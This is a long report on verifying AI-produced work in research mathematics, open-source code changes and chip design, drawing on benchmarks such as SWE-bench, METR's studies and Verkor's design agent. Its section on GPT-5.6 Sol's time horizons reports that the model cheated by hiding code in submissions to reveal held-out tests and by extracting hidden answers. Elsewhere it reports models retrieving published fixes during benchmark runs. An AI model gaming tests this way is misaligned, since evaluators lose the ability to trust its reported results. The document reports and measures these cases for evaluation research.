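Research proofs rarely end in an answer that a program can compare with a known answer. First Proof, a test from February 2026, had ten unpublished research problems set by 11 mathematicians. In the mathematicians' own trials, models including GPT-5.2 Pro produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert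 review. After consulting experts, OpenAI believed at least six of its own attempts were probably right, but other mathematicians then found possible holes in at least one of the six.

Refereeing a proof can also take far longer than producing it. Constantin Kogler, a researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study, spent ten days with a colleague understanding and rewriting a proof that GPT-6 Astra had found. Bañuelos (2026) reports in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* that OpenAI published a proof of the same conjecture four hours before Kogler posted his paper.

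At 20 person-days each (two people working for ten days), the roughly 216 October results without Lean proofs would take 4,320 person-days, or about 20 years of full-time work for one mathematician. The true figure could be very different, because this estimate rests on a single case and rewriting a proof takes longer than refereeing it. But referees already have other AI-assisted work to review. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April.

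It may be possible to train AI to write proofs even when there are too few people to grade them. In June 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao said of proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, that "You can't hire enough humans to grade those". The next month, an OpenAI model solved five of the six Olympiad problems in prose, and three former medallists graded its proofs. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* suggests that OpenAI had found a more general training method that didn't need expert feedback at every step.

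### Translating prose into Lean

A kernel check takes little computing, but somebody first has to translate the proof into a form the kernel can check. The Navier–Stokes translation took 17 hours without a team of human specialists writing it out, although OpenAI hasn't said how much computing it used. Each proof also needs its own translation, so the work can't be spread over thousands of attempts as it can with a test suite.

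The October release suggests that translating proofs into Lean still takes significant effort, or that some proofs can't easily be translated. OpenAI promised to keep adding Lean proofs, but in late November Infobae still reported that only about 42% of the main results had one.

Automatic translation is much less reliable for advanced mathematics than for school competition problems. One older system, given 128 tries at each statement, produced an acceptable translation for 93.2% of a set of competition problems but only 22.5% of statements from graduate textbooks. Newer models should do better. Research mathematics is harder to translate partly because Mathlib may not yet define the concepts it uses, in which case the translator has to write the definitions as well as the statement.

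People may not read those definitions very closely. Lean Pool, a public collection of Lean projects, uses automatic style checks and language-model review instead of Mathlib's strict human review. It grew from 129 projects and about 900,000 lines of code in July 2026 to 406 projects and 14.9 million lines in August. The kernel can check all those lines, but anyone who wants to know what a theorem means also has to read any definitions it uses from such a collection.

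### Bugs in formally verified software

Engineers use proof assistants and similar tools to prove that software meets its specification on every possible input, and chip designers do the same for parts of a design. A software proof still rests on assumptions about everything the program depends on, such as the network, the disk and the operating system.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi. All three coordinate several computers over a network. Through testing and code review, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results:

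- Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the operating system. Most came from wrong assumptions about how these behave.
- Three were in the specifications, which failed to say what the systems should do.
- Two were in the tools that ran the verification.

Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the verified protocols, the rules that the computers follow to stay in agreement. The 16 bugs they found were all outside the proofs. They then built a set of ordinary tests for the places where verified and unverified code meet, and these tests could detect 13 of the bugs.

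## Code changes that pass tests but may not be accepted

Most software has neither a formal proof nor an original program to compare it with. Developers check each change with tests they wrote themselves. On most large projects, a reviewer also reads each change and often rejects changes that pass the tests.

On an open-source project, a user writes an issue to report a bug or request a feature. A contributor then submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code. A maintainer decides whether to merge it into the project or send it back.

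### How SWE-bench grades a change

SWE-bench is a benchmark made from past issues in 12 open-source Python projects and the pull requests that resolved them. An agent gets the text of an issue and the code from before the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the checker then runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other already passes and should still pass afterwards, to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The agent never sees the tests, and its change has to pass all of them.

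Many of the original tasks had faults. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each task, and in 2024 published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then used it widely to report their progress in coding.

Reusing the tests took almost no effort because people had already written them for the original pull requests. But they wrote each set of tests to check one particular fix, which a maintainer was going to read anyway.

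### What maintainers look for

Maintainers are responsible for a change after they merge it, so they want readable code that follows the project's conventions and includes documentation and tests that will catch later mistakes. They also want the change to leave unrelated code alone.

Some of these requirements can be tested. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request to Pydantic, a Python library for validating data. The first version worked as intended but changed a public interface that other programs relied on. A reviewer suggested adding a new parameter instead, and the contributor did so. Both versions would have passed an ordinary test, but the first would have failed a compatibility test.

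He et al. built 303 tasks around requirements of this kind and gave them to agents running on four models. The agents produced 644 repairs that passed the ordinary tests, but 221 (34%) broke the extra requirement. The bugs were artificial, so this rate doesn't apply directly to everyday work. The tasks also left out review comments about naming, formatting and documentation, and any too vague to test, so a maintainer would probably have found more to object to.

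### METR's comparison of tests and maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a study that checked the same code changes with both automated tests and maintainer review. The Decoder names the researchers as Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush. They recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes, covering 95 issues, written by five AI models. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

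The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, without being told which changes humans had written. They accepted only 68% of them, though all 47 had been good enough to merge at the time. They rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, and much of their disagreement with the original decisions was about finishing touches.

METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68% baseline. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate would be 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were about 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

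The adjustment assumes that maintainers are too strict with human and AI changes by the same proportion. METR couldn't test this, but the gap is large enough that a moderate error in the baseline wouldn't remove it. The gap also appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection:

- The code was of poor quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards.
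- The change broke other code.
- The change didn't resolve the issue, or had bugs.

The types of failure varied between models. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failed changes worked and were just badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

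A change that works but is badly written is a false pass only if the test score is meant to measure whether a project could use the change. People often interpret test scores that way. METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These estimates are rough because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

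It's much less clear whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose about 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference could easily be due to chance. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

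METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable changes. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise a pull request after review. Better prompting might also have fixed many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that a project normally runs on every change. Those checks would have caught some problems before anybody read the code. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, so the results don't cover later models.

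### An earlier study with larger changes

The gap looked even wider in METR's *Research Update* from August 2025. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its changes, including four that had passed the tests, and found that none could be merged as it was.

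All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. One didn't correctly do what the task asked.

In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji and other characters made of several parts. Its version passed all 26 tests and worked as well as the human-written one. But it was longer, repeated work that a function in the project already did, and lacked proper tests and documentation. METR estimated that fixing these problems would take a person 15 minutes.

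METR very roughly estimates that the passing changes needed an average of 26 minutes of repair. The developers originally took 1.3 hours, so the agent might still have saved about 50 minutes on each change, minus the time to read its work.

The two studies differ in too many ways for their results to show a trend:

| | August 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18, from two projects | 95, from three other projects |
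| Average size of the human change | Over 500 lines | About 17 lines |
| Models | One | Five |
| Reviewers | METR staff | Maintainers of the projects |
| Missing tests | Counted against the agent | Ignored |
| Human changes as a baseline | None | 47, of which 68% were accepted |

Reviewers can find more to object to in a 500-line change than in a 17-line one, which may explain part of the difference in acceptance. The newer study also ignored missing tests, the only fault that all four passing changes shared in the 2025 study.

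### Results for 2026 models

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's comparison using models from 2026. The nearest equivalent is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks and set out what they would require before merging a solution. A solution scores zero if it misses any essential requirement; otherwise, its score depends on how many of the other criteria it meets.

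In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Newer models may do better, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0. The scores don't show whether the gap METR found has narrowed, because Lu and colleagues don't report how many solutions worked but failed on quality.

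Some of the requirements concern small details. One task asks for a helper function that prints warnings. Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, but if somebody later changed where the helper sends its text, only the first line would go to the new destination. The maintainer treated this as a reason not to merge.

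FrontierCode replaces some of a maintainer's reading with outcome checks. For example, it runs the agent's tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there can't have detected the bug. Other checks limit which files the agent may change. A model grader still has to read the code for style and design. Each task took its maintainer more than 40 hours to build, and the whole set took over 6,000 hours, so a maintainer with a single pull request to review would do better to read it.

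### Wrong changes that pass the tests

Some of the rejected changes in METR's study didn't work. One reason they still passed is that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request modified. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly* (2025) reports that, on average, 7.8% of the passing changes from three coding tools turned out to be wrong when checked against each project's full set of tests.

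Running more of the existing tests helps only if one of them covers the fault. *UTBoost* (2025) added new tests and corrected the program that reads test results. This exposed 169 code changes in SWE-bench Verified that had wrongly passed, and altered 11 of the 45 places on its leaderboard.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) first adds tests for parts of the changed code that the old tests never ran. It then generates plausible but wrong changes that pass the existing tests, and writes new tests to reject them. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) counted the resulting verdicts across 39 agents and found that the stronger tests rejected 2,682 of the 14,446 changes that had passed the old tests, or 18.6%.

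Some of those changes were correct but failed the stronger tests. Shen and colleagues rechecked 60 changes to Django, a web framework, that had passed the old tests and failed the new ones. They judged eight of them correct. Seven of the eight had failed over details that the issue never specified, such as the name of a helper function, and one had failed because of a broken test. They also reclassified three other changes from correct to wrong, which left 55 wrong changes. For 32 of those, the issue may not have required what the failing test checked. The share of passing changes that are clearly wrong could therefore be less than half of 18.6%.

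### What reviewers miss

AI models could do some of the reading. Shen and colleagues, two of whom work for a company whose software relies on AI review, had three Claude 5.5 models each review the 55 wrong changes and 35 correct ones at three levels of effort. The models could run the code and write their own tests. Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort did best, but still accepted 45% of the wrong changes. Across all models and effort levels, the reviewers accepted 59% of the wrong changes and rejected 9% of the correct ones.

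A review by Opus cost about 9 cents on average, so even a weak reviewer may be worth using. About 17% of the Django changes that pass their tests are wrong, according to the SWE-ABS verdicts. If reviewers made errors at the rates above, roughly 11% of the changes they accepted would be wrong.

People who read code miss problems too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers changes by coding agents that were meant to make software faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, nine produced no significant gain or made the software slower. Most of the tests merged with the fixes also passed on the old, slow code, so they gave no evidence that the fixes worked. An outcome check would have been better than reading in these cases, because a maintainer could have timed the program before and after the change.

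### Correct changes that fail the tests

Faulty tests cause false fails, just as wrong reference answers do in mathematics. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark. It chose the tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported.

OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks:

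- In 35.5%, the tests required details that the issue didn't mention. One task's tests import a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails before the tests can run.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra behaviour. One pull request had fixed three issues, but the task described only one of them.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI examined, which were ones a model often failed. That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't examine may include more. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were faulty.

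A faulty test can also reward a model for remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that wasn't in the issue, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes.

These faults also affect METR's March study, which assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. METR checked this on 31 failed changes covering 27 issues and found valid work on only one issue, but the sample wasn't random. If valid changes fail the tests more often than the sample suggests, maintainers would have accepted some of the changes METR counted as failures, and the 24-point gap is somewhat too large. This wouldn't affect the finding about changes that passed the tests.

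OpenAI advised other companies to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher reviewed their findings and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

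OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If that is right, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of the broken tasks had tests that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers thought this was the most common fault and found it in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents' review found it in 4.1%.

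Models can also look up the answer. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, the coding company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the published fix in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor blocked the model's access to the projects' history and restricted its internet use, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Because the drop was only 14.1 points, the model could probably have solved most of those tasks without looking anything up, but the original test results don't show which ones.

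### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers:

| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

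METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol made intermediate submissions with hidden code that revealed information about the held-out tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

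The tests couldn't distinguish these runs from honest ones. A test suite checks only what the agent submits, and a copied answer passes just as well as one the agent worked out. Held-out tests don't help once the agent has found a way to see them. A person or another model has to read the record of the run to check which commands the agent gave and which files it opened, and any cheating they miss still counts as success.

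The reader also has to decide what counts as cheating, which is sometimes a matter of opinion. METR believes the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If the instructions don't clearly rule out a shortcut, it may be hard to say whether an agent that took it broke the rules.

A modest number of reclassified runs can move the time horizon a long way because of how METR calculates it. METR fits a curve to the model's results, which can be written as

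p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t the time a person would need for the task, h the time horizon and b how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose, as an invented example, that b is 0.6. If an agent succeeds on 40% of 16-hour tasks, its horizon is about 8 hours. If reclassifying some runs raises that to 60%, the horizon becomes about 31 hours.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the suite has over 100 tasks, the longest of which take a person about a day. Few of them can therefore help estimate a horizon of 10 hours or more. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of those long tasks, which is why the middle estimate has such a wide interval.

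METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models.

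## Why chip verification takes about half of project time

A software team can usually release a fix after merging a faulty change, but a chip company can't alter circuits it has already manufactured, so its engineers try to find every serious bug beforehand. They have powerful checkers, including simulators and formal tools that test a design without anyone reading it. Even so, verification took roughly half of project time in Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people who work on chip projects.

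### From a specification to a manufactured chip

A chip project starts with a specification of what the chip must do, how fast it must run, and how much power and space it may use. Engineers then describe the circuits in a hardware description language such as Verilog. The description looks like program code, but it defines which values the circuits store and how those values change with each tick of the chip's clock.

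Software turns this description into a network of logic gates, decides where each gate goes, and routes the wires between them. This produces a layout, a file with the exact shapes in every layer of the chip. Each signal has to reach its destination before the next clock tick. If some signals are too slow, engineers rearrange the layout or rewrite the description, a process called timing closure. Rewriting the description can introduce bugs, so they have to rerun the tests.

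Tape-out is the release of the finished layout to the factory, which then makes a set of masks that work like stencils for printing each layer onto silicon. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) say in *Design Conductor* that a single tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars, and that bringing a new leading-edge chip to market costs well over $400 million. They work for Verkor, a start-up that designs chips with AI, so they have an interest in making the conventional process look expensive.

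A serious bug found after tape-out can force a respin, in which the company corrects the design, pays for new masks and manufactures the chip again, losing sales while it waits. In the cost formula from the first section, these losses make e, the harm from bad work that passes, extremely large. If a respin costs $30 million, a $100,000 check is worth running if it lowers the chance of a respin by more than a third of a percentage point. Chip teams therefore have reason to keep adding checks long after most software teams would have stopped.

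### What each kind of check establishes

A simulator runs the hardware description as a program. Engineers surround the design with a testbench, which supplies inputs and compares the outputs with those of a reference, usually a simpler program that does the same job. A pass shows that the design gave the right outputs for those inputs. Engineers write some tests by hand and also have the testbench generate random valid inputs. An engineer quoted in OneSpin's *Debug Tops Verification Tasks* says generated tests exercise a design far better than hand-written ones.

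The main limit on simulation is speed. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) ran a standard benchmark on a small processor. The benchmark took 11 seconds on a physical board and 3.91 hours in simulation. It lasted about 1.4 billion clock cycles, so the simulator ran at around 100,000 cycles a second. At that rate, simulating one second of a 3 GHz chip's operation would take more than eight hours, and bigger designs simulate more slowly.

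Ordinary simulation also misses some timing faults. Sigasi's *Verification is eating the schedule* cites a 2024 finding that 95% of designs have parts that run on separate clocks. A signal passing between two such parts can arrive just as the receiving circuit reads it, which may leave the circuit with an unpredictable value. Engineers need specialised tools to look for places where signals pass between clocks.

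Coverage measurement shows how much of the design the tests have exercised. It counts lines of the design description, circuit states, and combinations that engineers have listed, such as an interrupt arriving while a memory buffer is full. It reveals untested parts, but even high coverage doesn't show that the outputs were right, and it can't include a combination that nobody thought to list.

In formal property checking, an engineer writes a rule, such as "two devices never control the shared connection at the same time", and the tool tries to prove that no sequence of inputs can break it. As with a proof kernel, a successful proof covers every case but establishes only the rule as written. If the rule can be broken, the tool can produce a sequence that breaks it, which gives the engineer a good start on finding the cause.

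Large designs are hard to check with formal tools. A circuit that stores just 300 bits has 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, possible states. The tools analyze many states at once, but they can still run out of time or memory. Sometimes they can prove a rule only for a limited number of clock cycles after the chip starts.

Engineers run real software on a chip design before tape-out using emulators, large machines built to imitate the design, or FPGAs, chips whose circuits they can reconfigure. *Siemens and Arm Verify Arm AGI CPU for Next-Generation Agentic AI Infrastructure* (Cox, 2026) describes how Arm used emulators on a data-centre processor, first on its subsystems and then on the whole chip.

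NVIDIA's engineers ran trillions of cycles in days on FPGA prototypes, according to Siemens (2026), which sells this equipment. Siemens puts the practical limit for simulation and emulation at a few billion cycles. Even ten trillion cycles is less than an hour of operation for a chip running at 3 GHz. Engineers also see less of what happens inside an FPGA than inside a simulation, so they may have to reproduce a failure in the simulator to find its cause.

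Long runs matter because some faults take time to appear. AI agents working for Itoh and Kadomoto changed a part of their processor that predicts what a program will do next. The changed version used fewer clock cycles in a short test of 10 iterations, but 10% more over 8,000. From iteration 238 onwards, it was stuck in a state that made some instructions wait unnecessarily. The fault slowed the processor but didn't produce a wrong answer, and the full simulation that confirmed it took more than three hours.

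A single test usually takes very little computing time, but a complicated chip can get into a huge number of situations, and engineers need to test as many of them as possible. According to Express Computer's *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design, powered by NVIDIA* (2026), thousands of engineers at NVIDIA use billions of computing hours a year on verification tests. The figure comes from an announcement by Cadence, which sells the simulators.

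### The 2026 survey

Siemens EDA, which sells verification software, has run its survey with Wilson Research Group since 2007. The 2026 participants include 320 people working on chips with fixed circuits and 284 working on FPGA designs.

Verification's share of project time doesn't seem to have grown much. For chips with fixed circuits, Siemens gives an average of 49% in 2007 and 56% in both 2010 and 2012. The share varies widely between projects. A team that mostly combines blocks from earlier chips may need little verification, while some projects spend more than 80% of their time on it. People in the industry often quote 70%, but Foster (2013), who reports the survey's results, declined to endorse that figure and said he would find it difficult to put a number on the effort.

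The survey also asks about first-silicon success, which means that the first manufactured version of a chip is good enough to go into production. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* reports that only 5% of chip respondents achieved it, compared with 14.4% in 2024. Earlier results come from Siemens for 2016 and from Flaherty, in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*, for 2020 and 2022:

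| Survey | First-silicon success | Recruitment, according to Siemens EDA's later account |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 33% | Industry lists |
| 2020 | 32% | Industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14.4% | Sample provider |
| 2026 | 5% | Sample provider |

If all 320 chip respondents answered the question, 5% is 16 people. A random sample of 320 would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall since 2024. A change in who answered could explain some of it.

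Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says that in 2024 the company stopped recruiting survey respondents from industry lists and began using a sample provider, which screens people for relevant experience. It warns against treating results from before and after the change as if they measured the same population. The new method seems to have brought in more people responsible for whole systems, who may hear about more kinds of failure.

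However, the company has given conflicting accounts of the change. Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* on the 2024 results describes a random sample drawn from industry lists. If that is right, the method changed after the 2024 survey, and the fall from 14.4% to 5% is measured between two groups that were recruited differently.

Siemens suggests that the problem has changed because more chips now contain several processors or AI accelerators, depend on their own software, and must meet safety and security requirements. Respondents blamed respins on firmware, power, clocking and security as well as ordinary logic errors. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* adds that designs need more verification than their schedules allow. In 2025, Foster also pointed to companies that used to buy standard chips and now design their own, saying these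 companies need experienced teams and disciplined methods to succeed.

The most advanced chips don't seem to explain the low first-time success rate, though people working on processors and AI accelerators were especially well represented in 2026. When the rate fell to 14%, Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg* argued that there were too few leading-edge designs to account for the drop. The 2014 and 2016 surveys had also found that smaller designs were less likely to succeed first time.

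Siemens says the study doesn't establish any of these factors as a cause. Several things changed at once, and a survey like this can't separate their effects. The results do show that spending about half of project time on verification is often not enough to find every serious bug before manufacture.

### How verification engineers spend their time

Simulators can run tests all night without supervision, but someone has to deal with the failures. According to Sigasi, which sells tools for catching errors early, verification engineers spent 47% of their time debugging in 2024. In an older survey quoted by Breker (2014), debugging took 36%, creating and running tests 23%, and building testbenches 22%.

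Debugging takes so long because a failed test shows that two results differ without showing why. The fault may be in the design, the testbench or the reference, and the recording an engineer must search can be hundreds of gigabytes. Siemens' *Part 8* notes that debugging time varies too much between projects for managers to predict it from past ones.

The same page shows that design engineers spent 49% of their time on verification in 2022, and that an average project had about as many verification engineers as design engineers. If the verification engineers did nothing else, the two groups together spent about three-quarters of their time on verification. This estimate is rough because the survey counted engineers at each project's peak, but it suggests that verification takes a larger share of engineers' time than of project time. Processor projects can have five verification engineers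 for every design engineer.

AI tools already help with debugging, one of their leading uses according to Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification*. Among the 2026 participants, 82.8% used AI beyond trials, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly across their verification work. The survey's broad definition of AI included older machine-learning and optimisation methods.

### A processor designed in 12 hours

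Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, has taken a simple processor from a specification to a layout. Krishna and colleagues gave the agent a 219-word list of requirements, some manuals and Spike, a simulator for programs written for RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. Spike shows what each instruction should do, so it served as the reference, like the original programs in MirrorCode. After 12 hours without human help, the agent had produced several versions of a processor called VerCore.

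The agent wrote a design proposal and reviewed it. It then wrote each module with a testbench, and fixed the module until it passed. Next, it ran whole programs on the assembled processor and compared the processor's register and memory operations with Spike's. (Registers are small stores for the values a processor is working on.) When all the test programs passed, the agent worked on timing and generated the layout.

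In one comparison, Spike wrote to register 2, but the processor wrote to register 5. The agent searched a recording of 403 signals and found the cause. The processor had already fetched the next instruction when the program jumped elsewhere, and it carried out that instruction instead of discarding it.

Spike couldn't check how fast the processor was, because it simulates what instructions do, not how long a particular design takes to run them. So the requirements set a limit of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, and the agent added a cycle counter to its testbench and made sure the design met the limit. When the requirements didn't include this limit, the agent sometimes produced a processor that was significantly slower at handling branches and at passing results between instructions.

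The finished processor ran at 1.48 GHz in simulation. At that speed, a design that needs 1.5 cycles per instruction completes about 990 million instructions a second and one that needs 2 completes 740 million, though both could match Spike perfectly. The requirements also included a target of 1.6 GHz, which VerCore missed. Verkor stopped the agent after a certain amount of computing, so a longer run might have come closer.

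These are Verkor's claims about its own product, and no one appears to have manufactured VerCore. Kundu notes in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that Verkor had validated it only in simulation. The layout also uses an academic design kit, which Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec* says is not a production process.

In July 2026, Embedder and Verkor (2026) announced that an FPGA version was fully operational. This is better evidence that the logic works, but an FPGA doesn't use the agent's layout. According to daily.dev's *How Agentic AI Chip Design Built a Full RISC-V Core*, Verkor estimates that a production-ready design would still need 5 to 10 experts.

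A similar experiment at least makes the basic achievement more believable. Hsu (2026), in *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, used a publicly available Claude model to design a comparable processor with the same academic kit. The processor passed all 40 standard tests at three stages of the design, though this work also stopped at the layout. The tokens for the four runs cost $9.80.

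### An accelerator designed in 80 hours

The next version of Verkor's agent used models released in April 2026. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes four of the agent's designs. The largest, VerTQ, is an accelerator for language models. It uses TurboQuant, a method Google announced in March 2026 for compressing the data a model stores about the text it has already processed. The agent started from a short brief, the TurboQuant papers and an existing software version, and took about 80 hours to produce an FPGA layout. The team knew of no hardware version for the agent to copy.

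The software version was a less convenient reference than Spike because the outputs didn't match exactly. The agent used less precise arithmetic where it could to make the circuits smaller, so small differences were normal, but any of them could also have come from a bug. The agent had to trace each one to its source. Most turned out to be reasonable compromises between accuracy and circuit size, but the agent also found a bug that made a circuit for calculating exponentials too inaccurate in some situations.

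The test of the whole system was also limited. It included all 36 layers of a small language model, but Verkor had so few simulation servers that the model could process a context of only 64 tokens (words or parts of words). Krishna and colleagues mention that faster equipment could test 32,000 tokens, about 500 times as many. The test could have missed a fault that appears only with longer texts.

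Verification and timing closure used the most tokens across Verkor's designs, much as they take the most work for human teams. Krishna and colleagues also name human review as the major bottleneck. The only remedy they have found is for designers to think through the limits on power, performance and area before the agent starts. People therefore still had to review the work despite the agent's tests, and the remedy means more work for whoever writes the specification.

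They don't report manufacturing any of the four designs. They estimated how much chip area VerTQ would take up in a production process, but ran all its system tests in simulation.

### 918,000 tests of an adder

One of the other designs is a small circuit that adds or subtracts two 32-bit floating-point numbers. The agent checked it with 918,000 test vectors, each a pair of inputs with a known correct output. The number of possible pairs is

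2^32 × 2^32 = 2^64 ≈ 1.8 × 10^19

so the tests covered

918,000 / (1.8 × 10^19) ≈ 5 × 10^−14

of them, or one pair in 20 trillion.

The adder accepts a new pair of numbers on every clock cycle. Itoh and Kadomoto's simulator runs 100,000 cycles a second, so all 918,000 tests would take about nine seconds, but testing every possible pair would take almost 6 million years. Even the finished adder, which can do 896 million additions a second, would take about 650 years.

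The testing was stronger than the tiny fraction suggests, because the strength of evidence from a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the number of possible inputs. If all 918,000 pairs had been random and had passed, the calculation used earlier for rebuilt programs would put the failure rate below 3.3 in a million, with 95% confidence. That would be excellent for many programs, but at full speed the adder could still produce about 2,900 wrong results a second.

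Random pairs also rarely reach the difficult cases. A floating-point number has an exponent that sets its size, and in about 80% of random pairs the exponents differ so much that the smaller number doesn't affect the result. Pairs that cancel out exactly are a classic source of trouble, but 918,000 random pairs would have only about a 1 in 4,700 chance of including one.

The agent therefore added chosen corner cases to its random tests. An engineer who knows how adders work can pick pairs of numbers that cancel, pairs whose sum is exactly halfway between two representable values, and pairs whose sum is too large to represent. There are 262,144 combinations of signs and exponents, so 918,000 well-chosen tests could cover each combination three times and leave over 130,000 for other cases.

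Random tests work much better on some other circuits. Verkor's agent also built an encryption circuit and tested it with about 100,000 random inputs, along with standard examples. The circuit contains 160 lookup tables with 256 entries each. The random inputs would use each entry about 390 times, and encryption spreads the effect of a wrong entry across the output. The tests would therefore very probably catch a mistake in any entry, even though they covered a far smaller fraction of possible inputs than the adder's tests did.

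A formal tool may check an adder better than any set of tests could. It treats the 64 input bits as unknowns and tries to prove that the circuit and the reference always agree. An adder suits this method because each result depends only on the current pair of inputs. However, Krishna and colleagues report only tests.

A proof would still depend on the reference, which the agent wrote using NumPy, a Python library. NumPy normally handles extremely small numbers that the adder was allowed to treat as zero, so the agent couldn't use NumPy's answers unchanged. If the agent misread the requirements the same way in both the adder and the reference, the two would agree and the check would pass.

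### From one circuit to a whole chip

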